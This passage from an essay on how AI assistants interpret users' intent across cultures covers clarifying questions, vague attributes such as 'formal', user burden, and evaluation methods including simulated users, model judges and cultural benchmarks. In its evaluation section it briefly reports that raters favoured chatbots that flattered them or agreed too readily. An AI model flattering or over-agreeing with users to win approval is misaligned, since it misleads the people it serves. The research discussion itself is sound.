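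The Vietnamese recordings fit this theory but don't test it. Sidnell and Vũ explain them by an unequal division of the work of understanding, and they didn't measure embarrassment.

Abbaschian cites a 2016 study in which people were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. This may seem surprising, since users have no real reason to worry about offending a chat assistant. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) does give examples of students correcting ChatGPT, such as "no i mean without using boolean". But an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who answers its question has understood the question.

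### How users respond to questions

Evidence on how people from different backgrounds react to an assistant's questions is mostly indirect. Some people want assistants to ask more questions. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), one participant criticized ChatGPT for giving "one-size-fits-all" advice without trying to clarify their situation, which they associated with a lack of empathy.

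Other people may want the assistant to work out more for itself. Japanese respondents in *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024) imagined assistants that could "read the room" and act without being asked, while Americans more often imagined personal conversations.

Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) describes a survey of 348 European American, African American and Chinese participants. Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans were similar to European Americans on control and between the other two groups on connection. These results don't justify having an assistant ask Chinese users fewer questions, because Chinese participants still wanted control on average, the samples were fairly small, and participants answered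 questions about an imagined ideal AI rather than being observed using a real one.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its content. In *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), a user who mixed two languages in his commands suggested that a voice assistant offer to switch to his regional language. That would acknowledge how he speaks and fix the problem. Another participant thought it would be strange for a company's product to say "we hear you, but we don't understand you".

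Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and half received a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

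| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They had some reason to accept more recommendations, since these reflected the preferences they had given. But they also accepted more faulty ones, especially when the mistake was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere). If an assistant asks whether to suggest another evening and then suggests one when the employee is away, the employee may be more likely to miss the mistake.

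All 180 participants spoke English as their first language, so the study can't show whether second-language users react the same way. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university. All 15 who spoke English as a foreign language described rephrasing their prompts, compared with 17 of the 21 others. But they weren't more likely to mention being misinterpreted (12 of the 15 did, compared with 19 of the 21 others). These figures count people rather than incidents, so they don't show how often either group had to rephrase.

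One of the second-language students asked for a recipe using only ingredients they had at home, and the assistant suggested extra groceries three times. The student learned to write more specific prompts and was "even rude" at times. Asking whether shopping was an option wouldn't have helped, because the student had already answered that.

### Words such as "formal" and "cosy"

A clear answer to a question may still contain a word with many meanings. Suppose the employee replies, "Make it formal." An American might mean avoiding slang and contractions, a German might mean using the pronoun *Sie* and a surname, and a Korean might mean using a particular verb ending. Someone who asks for a "cosy" restaurant might want a small room, soft lighting or somewhere quiet.

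Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such qualities soft attributes and define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. They tested this definition with 62 people and 50 descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Descriptions that people rated as softer tended to produce more distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73. Individuals often disagreed about how soft a description was, but their average ratings were more consistent.

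Their system, AttriFy, estimates softness by having a language model write ten ways to judge whether an essay fits the description. It then measures how many different meanings these effectively contain, from one if all ten are identical to ten if they are all unrelated, and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it asks for clarification before proposing a way to measure the quality. Between 30 and 65, it makes a proposal and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it makes a proposal and invites the user to suggest something else.

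The score correlated well with human ratings (0.74), but it depends on which interpretations the model can generate. If all ten of its interpretations of "formal" came from American offices, the score would be low and the system would be unlikely to ask. Knowing less about how the user's community uses a word could therefore make an assistant more confident about its meaning.

Holter and colleagues compared AttriFy with an ordinary chat system that had the same tools but made proposals at every step. The 32 participants, all native English speakers, found both helpful, and their ratings of how well they could express what they meant didn't differ significantly between the two systems. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose AttriFy, 16 chose the ordinary chat and four had no preference.

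More conversation didn't reliably narrow the meaning. Between one answer and the next on the same topic, softness rose in 46% of cases and fell in 48%. One participant began by asking for strong reasoning, then added requirements about evidence, credible sources and how to integrate findings. The softness score rose from 39 to 62 because each requirement raised new questions about how to measure it. A sample sentence may show what a user means by "formal" more quickly than another definition would.

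### When the user departs from the norm

Suppose an employee in Seoul asks an assistant for a two-line message declining a boss's invitation, with no apology, but the assistant's database includes a rule that Koreans should apologise in this situation. The rule may be accurate about the custom, but the employee's words are better evidence of what this employee wants.

Some invented numbers show how much better. Suppose 70% of people in the employee's group want the softened note. Suppose also that 95% of those who want the plain note would type this request, and that 2% of those who want the softened one would type it by mistake or for some other reason. The probability that the employee wants the plain note is then

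(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

Even if 90% of the group preferred the softened note, the probability would be about 84%. The group default is unnecessary once the user has said what they want.

A claim about other people is different, because the user can be wrong about it.

| What the user says | What it is about | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want to apologise." | The user | Follow it |
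| "My boss likes short notes." | Someone the user knows | Normally rely on it |
| "Nobody in Korea uses titles at work any more." | People in general | Check it and mention any doubt |

In the last case, the assistant could explain that many Korean offices still use titles and that leaving them out might offend the boss. If the employee still wants no titles, the assistant should leave them out. This corrects the factual claim without overruling the preference. Developers also need to distinguish false claims from preferences in training, since the CultureLens models that learned to resist false norms became less likely to follow genuine requests.

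This rule comes from reasoning about evidence rather than from an experiment. PragAlign supports it in that it doesn't infer a reply from a cultural label, but Zhong and Hachisuka didn't test what happens when a user contradicts a norm.

The rule also has exceptions. "Don't go to any trouble" may be a courtesy rather than an instruction, and a preference about one note may not apply to the next. The assistant should ask if a statement seems to conflict with something else the user has said, but not just because it conflicts with what most people in the user's country would say.

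### Who has to explain

People whose circumstances differ from a system's assumptions have more to explain. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) uses its title term for the extra work these users do to make AI usable. The researchers surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and could classify the problems of 385. Of those 385, about 52% reported cultural or linguistic problems, which can lead people to rephrase prompts or adopt a more Western tone. Another 14% reported trouble with how they had to interact with the system, such as having to learn special prompting techniques.

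Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports similar problems from a survey of 81 people in more than 22 countries. Of those whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% had switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they thought the answers would be better. Of all respondents, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. One respondent asked in Kajkavian, a Croatian regional variety, whether the number eleven tram was running and couldn't get an answer, but could ask in English about a Toronto subway line by any of its nicknames and get a correct one.

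Neither survey can show how much more work these users do than, say, Americans. Oyemike and colleagues had no comparison group outside Kenya and Nigeria. Cohere, an AI company, recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, and half of them worked in technology or engineering. Still, both surveys document work that a developer would miss by checking only whether users eventually got a good answer.

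Even a sensible rule, such as asking only when uncertain, can add to the inequality between users, because the system will ask more questions of people it has little data on. Suppose it asks one person a question on 5% of requests and another on 40%, and each question takes 20 seconds to answer. Over 500 requests, the first person spends about 8 minutes answering and the second about 67. Asking the second person less often would save time but produce more wrong responses, while better defaults for people like them would reduce both the time spent and the errors.

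Second-language users may be at a further disadvantage when they answer a clarifying question, because their answer becomes part of the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues found a link between weaker English and somewhat worse replies. Letting people answer in the language they prefer, or by choosing a sample sentence, would remove some of that disadvantage.

### Remembering answers and showing options

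Remembering an answer can spare the user from explaining the same thing again, provided the system records what the answer was about. If the employee was talking about one boss, "wants two-line refusals to this boss, without an apology" is a more useful record than "prefers short notes", which is too broad. PragAlign's labels would also help by separating what the user said from what the system inferred. Without them, the system could later mistake a guess for a stated preference.

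Users also need a way to see and change what the system has stored. Within a session, AttriFy shows each proposed interpretation next to the conversation that led to it and lets the user change an earlier decision. An assistant with long-term memory could show users a plain list of their stored preferences and let them edit it.

The assistant can also show the employee two drafts instead of asking a question, but the employee's approval of one is weak evidence that they checked it. Participants in Holter and colleagues' study accepted about nine in ten of the proposed measures with either system, yet 38% of the measures scored more than half of a sample of essays at zero.

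Users can choose more easily when the difference between the options is easy to see. For the dinner note, the assistant could write one refusal and show the apology and the reason as an optional extra sentence. The employee could then keep, delete or replace that sentence without comparing two whole notes.

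## Testing whether the system understood the user

An employee might send a note an AI assistant wrote because it was exactly what they wanted, or just because they were in a hurry. To find out whether the assistant understood the request, researchers need a record, independent of the assistant's answer, of what the employee wanted.

Success means that the user gets the result they wanted, including the parts they left unsaid. Few researchers measure this directly, and most use a substitute for the user's intent. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found that only two of 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference included studies with real end users.

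| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with survey answers | Whether a model reproduces a group's stated values | What anyone meant by a request |
| Agreement with native speakers | Whether an answer would seem normal in a community | Whether this user wants the normal answer |
| Recovery of hidden details | Whether questions bring out facts the user already has | Whether the system can help with a preference the user hasn't formed yet |
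| Raters' preferences | Which of several answers people like best | Whether the person who made the request wanted that answer |
| The user's own confirmation | Whether the user accepts the result | Whether they checked it or were just being polite |

Comparing a model's answers with people's survey responses is the least direct test of whether it understood what a user meant, and *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects it even as a test of cultural alignment. The scores are also unstable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that measurement noise was larger than the cultural differences between models for 42% of valid pairs of model and question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that a model can match people's average answer to each question even when its answers relate to one another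 differently from people's.

Native speakers are better judges of manners, but nearly one in five of their own replies did not match TaarofBench's expected answers where taarof was called for. Researchers can also hide details and check whether the system recovers them. This test has a definite right answer, but only because the researchers decided in advance what the user meant.

Raters can prefer replies for the wrong reasons. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The odds that people chose a first reply were 57% higher for each extra 100 characters it contained. Even after the researchers controlled for length, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them or agreed too readily. The people who ranked PragAlign's replies hadn't sent the requests themselves, so they could judge only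 which reply suited the scenario.

The user's own verdict is the closest of the five to intent, but it is noisy. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated and ranked chatbots in the same session, yet the chatbot they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 69% of trials. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if slightly better. A small difference in users' verdicts on two systems therefore means little unless many people have judged them.

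### Multiple-choice questions and model judges

Models in CultureLens often picked the right behaviour from a list but didn't suggest it in their own advice. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found a much larger gap. They wrote 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria and asked models each one in two forms, as multiple choice with four options and as a request for a short explanation. On the 59 questions whose explanations an Igbo linguist graded, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

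One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family. A wrong option recommends "equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A model could easily reject that option without knowing the proverb.

Some of the gap is unavoidable, since explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, and a single linguist set the standard for "fully correct". Both models are also fairly old. But *MyCulture* (2025), a test of knowledge about Malaysia, also reports that accuracy fell by more than 17% when models had no predefined options to choose from. An assistant has to write the dinner note itself, so a test that lets it choose between two finished notes will probably overstate its ability.

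Free-form answers take longer to grade, so researchers often give the job to another model. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades for the other models with the linguist's. They used weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.83 for the quality of the language but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini was much too lenient. (With only one human grader, some of the disagreement could be the linguist's own idiosyncrasy.)

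Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem with a research assistant that tailors its reports to a researcher's interests. It did well in tests with synthetic users and model judges. The team then interviewed 21 researchers while they used it. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed, such as claims about a researcher's work that applied to only some of their papers. Four model judges then tried to predict which outputs the researchers had disliked. Even with definitions of each error and worked examples, none did better than always giving the more common answer. A judge that has only a profile can check an answer against it, but can't tell whether the profile describes the person accurately.

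### Simulated users who know what they want

A simulated user's prompt usually states the user's whole intent, while a real user may be vague, impatient or undecided. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent. Simulators tended to give more information at once and complain less. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

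Simulated users can distort a test of clarifying questions in either direction. A simulated employee who volunteers that they want two lines and no apology makes a question look unnecessary, while one who says nothing until asked and then answers perfectly makes it look more useful than it would be with a real employee. Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing roles from written instructions, so they had clearer goals than many real customers.

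Simulated users can be convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But a realistic transcript doesn't ensure that a simulator can predict one person's verdict. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, hold its own conversations with the four chatbots and rank them. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking but picked the participant's own favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Simulators are therefore useful for narrowing down a list of systems before people test them.

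### Country labels on both sides

Researchers sometimes use the same country label to build a system and to score it. Miao and colleagues did this in CAPRI, where the user's country determines both the cues and the correct unit. That works for standardised units, but not for the dinner note. Suppose a developer makes the softened version a country's default because 70% of employees there want it. If the answer key also uses the majority's preference, the system scores 100%, although the other 30% get the wrong note. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the key would still treat the majority's preference as correct for everyone.

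A test of whether the system understood the user should score each result against what that person asked for or said they wanted. Arif and colleagues separate personal requests from norms in part of their training data. In their instructions, they describe a norm as what people usually expect "when no one has asked otherwise", and treat a personal request as a separate fact.

### Users who accept a wrong result

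Users may also approve a result because criticism seems rude. *Culture and International Usability Testing*, by Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones, describes an experiment from the early 2000s in which 16 Indian graduate students in the United States tried a website with deliberate design faults. An Indian interviewer questioned half of them, and an Anglo-American interviewer questioned the other half. The students questioned by the American reported fewer problems, made more positive comments and rated the site higher.

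The study used one interviewer of each background, so the difference could have come from the two individuals, and it did not test an AI system. But Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones cite research by Clifford Nass showing that people apply social rules to computers too. Surveys also suffer from acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this bias in people.

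"Is this what you wanted?" is therefore a poor test question. Asking which of several notes the employee would send, and what they would change, makes criticism easier. Researchers can also include some notes that contradict what the person said they wanted, and count how many people accept them. If *a* is the share of ordinary notes that people accept and *f* is the share of deliberately wrong ones, the share that really suited them is roughly

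s = (a − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose two groups each accept 85% of their notes, including every note that suits them. If the first group also accepts 10% of the notes that don't suit them and the second accepts 50%, the system's true success rate is about 83% for the first group and 70% for the second. The approval ratings would not show this difference.

### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Researchers use terms such as "cultural awareness" and "cultural competence" loosely, so a high score on one test can be mistaken for evidence of a different ability. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of capability. The levels come from research on how people communicate across cultures, but they cover only behaviour that can appear in a model's text, not human motives and attitudes.

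- **Cultural awareness** is accurate knowledge of a culture. Researchers can test it with factual questions.
- **Cultural sensitivity** is the ability to present that knowledge respectfully, without treating one culture as the standard. Experts can judge it from a single answer.
- **Cultural competence** is the ability to adapt as a conversation reveals more. A test needs several turns, with new information after the model's first answer.

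In one example, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model shows awareness if its answer reflects that Japanese workplaces tend to value formality, and sensitivity if it doesn't present this as a rule for every Japanese office. If the user then mentions that the colleague dislikes formality, a competent model changes the apology.

Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that the levels overlap and don't cover every useful ability. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026), for instance, proposes a different set that includes detecting that an interaction is culturally sensitive. Competence comes closest to understanding a user's intent, but a researcher could still score a long conversation against national norms. A model might then pass at all three levels and still write a note the employee doesn't want.

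### Culturally-Aware Conversations

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, tried to test conversational style rather than facts. With advice from four professors, they chose six situations in which good manners vary between cultures, such as giving criticism and offering food. They paired each with eight relationships, including boss and employee, neighbours, and grandparent and grandchild. OpenAI's o3 wrote a conversation for each of the 48 combinations, with a fixed opening line and five possible replies. The replies have much the same content but range in style, for example from very polite to rude.

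Three people from each of eight countries then chose the most suitable reply to each opening. To allow for disagreement, the researchers accepted a range of replies for each country:

μ ± 0.674σ

Here μ is the average of the three choices, numbered 1 to 5, and σ is their standard deviation. If people's choices were normally distributed, this range would contain the middle half of them. The researchers rounded its ends to whole numbers and counted a model as correct if it picked a reply within the range.

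Averaged over five models, accuracy was 64% for the United States and the Netherlands, 49% for India and between 52% and 59% for China, Japan, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms.

The scoring makes that hard to establish. Suppose two Mexican raters choose reply 1 and the third chooses reply 5. The accepted range then runs from 1 to 4, which includes three replies that nobody chose and leaves out one that somebody did. A random guess would be right 80% of the time, compared with 20% if all three raters had agreed. Some of the differences between countries may therefore reflect how much the raters disagreed, and Havaldar and colleagues don't report how well guessing would do in each country. With 48 conversations, each model's score for a country also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

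The human choices are interesting in their own right. Indian raters, for example, favoured more expressions of gratitude at work than within the family.

This benchmark doesn't meet Nejadgholi and colleagues' own definition of a competence test, though they list it as one. The model picks one reply to a fixed opening and never has to adapt to anything new. The model also has to say what suits a country, so the benchmark can't show whether the model would find out what one person wants.

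### Comparing five conditions on the same requests

A direct test would have one model answer the same requests with different information about the user:

1. No background.
2. The user's country.
3. The user's history, such as notes they have written or edited.
4. The answer to one clarifying question.
5. The user's country and the answer to one question.

Participants should bring real requests and write down what they want before they see any results. The system must not have access to this description. Participants should then answer the clarifying question from each of the two conditions that include one, because the question may differ when the system is given the country. Collecting every answer before showing any results also keeps the comparison blind, since participants would otherwise recognise which note followed a question.

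The model then writes five notes for each participant, who sees them in random order without labels. Participants say which notes they would send and what they would change. A separate judge, who also doesn't know which condition each note came from, compares each note with the participant's written description. If a participant accepts a note that contradicts their description, they may have changed their mind, missed the problem or been polite, so the researchers should ask why.

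No one appears to have published a comparison of all five conditions. Tenzer and colleagues compared three levels of cultural guidance on the same emails, but the judges were readers rather than the people who wrote the emails.

*PRISM-X* comes closest to testing whether the system understood the user. Its participants had described themselves and rated chatbot answers two years earlier. In the new experiment, each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama. After the first reply, they chose the ordinary version 22.0% of the time, the version with information about them in its prompt 17.7%, the version fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings 28.5%, and the version also fine-tuned to reflect their own ratings 31.8%.

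Prompts with personal information scored lower than prompts without it, largely because they produced shorter replies. Some included only demographic information, while others included a profile that also drew on the person's earlier conversations and ratings. The demographic prompts averaged 52 out of 100 and the profiles 59, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the prompting methods as minimal. Fine-tuning for the individual scored only about 1.5 points higher than fine-tuning on everyone's ratings. The prompted versions used fairly small models, so newer ones might make better use of the same information. The experiment didn't include a clarifying question, and participants didn't write down the result they wanted before each conversation.

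Another useful test would give the system a user's history and also let it ask a question. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, reports that agents with more of a user's history asked fewer unnecessary questions but were no better at recognising what the history left unresolved.

### An example with 200 employees

Suppose 200 employees from one country ask for the dinner note, and 140 want it softened while 60 want it plain. The system writes the plain note when it has no background and the softened one when it has the country label. Suppose also that a person's history points to the right note 75% of the time, and that answers to the question are right 90% of the time.

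| Condition | Satisfied, of the 140 who want it softened | Satisfied, of the 60 who want it plain | Total | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Country label | 140 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Personal history | 105 | 45 | 150 | 0 |
| One question | 126 | 54 | 180 | 200 |
| Label plus question | 126 | 54 | 180 | 200 |

Using the label satisfies 70% of employees, with a margin of error of about 6 points, but none of those who want the plain note. Asking one question satisfies about 90% of those who want the plain note and about 90% of those who don't. However, fourteen employees who would have received the right note under the label get the wrong one because they misread the question or answered carelessly.

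Using the group label as well as asking the question changes nothing here, because the employee's own answer is stronger evidence. If an employee answers "plain", there is about a 79% chance that they want the plain note, even though most of the group wants the softened one. The label would outweigh the answer only if answers were less than 70% reliable. In practice, the label could still help the system decide what to ask.

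### Reporting subgroups and burden

The overall success rate doesn't show which employees the system fails. A system that satisfies all 140 employees in the majority and none of the other 60 has the same 70% success rate as one that satisfies 98 of the 140 and 42 of the 60. Researchers should therefore report results separately for people who want the usual result and people who don't, and recruit enough people who don't. If only ten employees in a study wanted the plain note, one person would change that group's success rate by 10 points.

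Differences between demographic subgroups matter too, and comparing users by country may miss them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria use an AI agent for retail tasks. Among adults under 35, success rates didn't differ significantly between countries. Within the United States, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall American rate of 45.2% doesn't show these gaps. Simulated users also predicted the agent's success less accurately for the AAVE speakers, so tests with simulated users could have missed the problem.

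In the example, asking everyone satisfies 40 more employees than using the label does, but takes five questions for each additional satisfied employee. Researchers should measure this burden separately, in a trial where people use each version normally, and record how many questions people answer, how long this takes and how many give up, again by subgroup. If second-language users take three times as long to answer, the average will understate the burden on them.

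How people feel about answering a system's questions depends on what they get in return. Users surveyed by Balepur and colleagues disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request, and many of those interviewed wanted to tell the system about themselves once. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated the acceptability of methods that learn from stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history. A system that asks nothing saves users some work, but many may dislike how it infers what they want.
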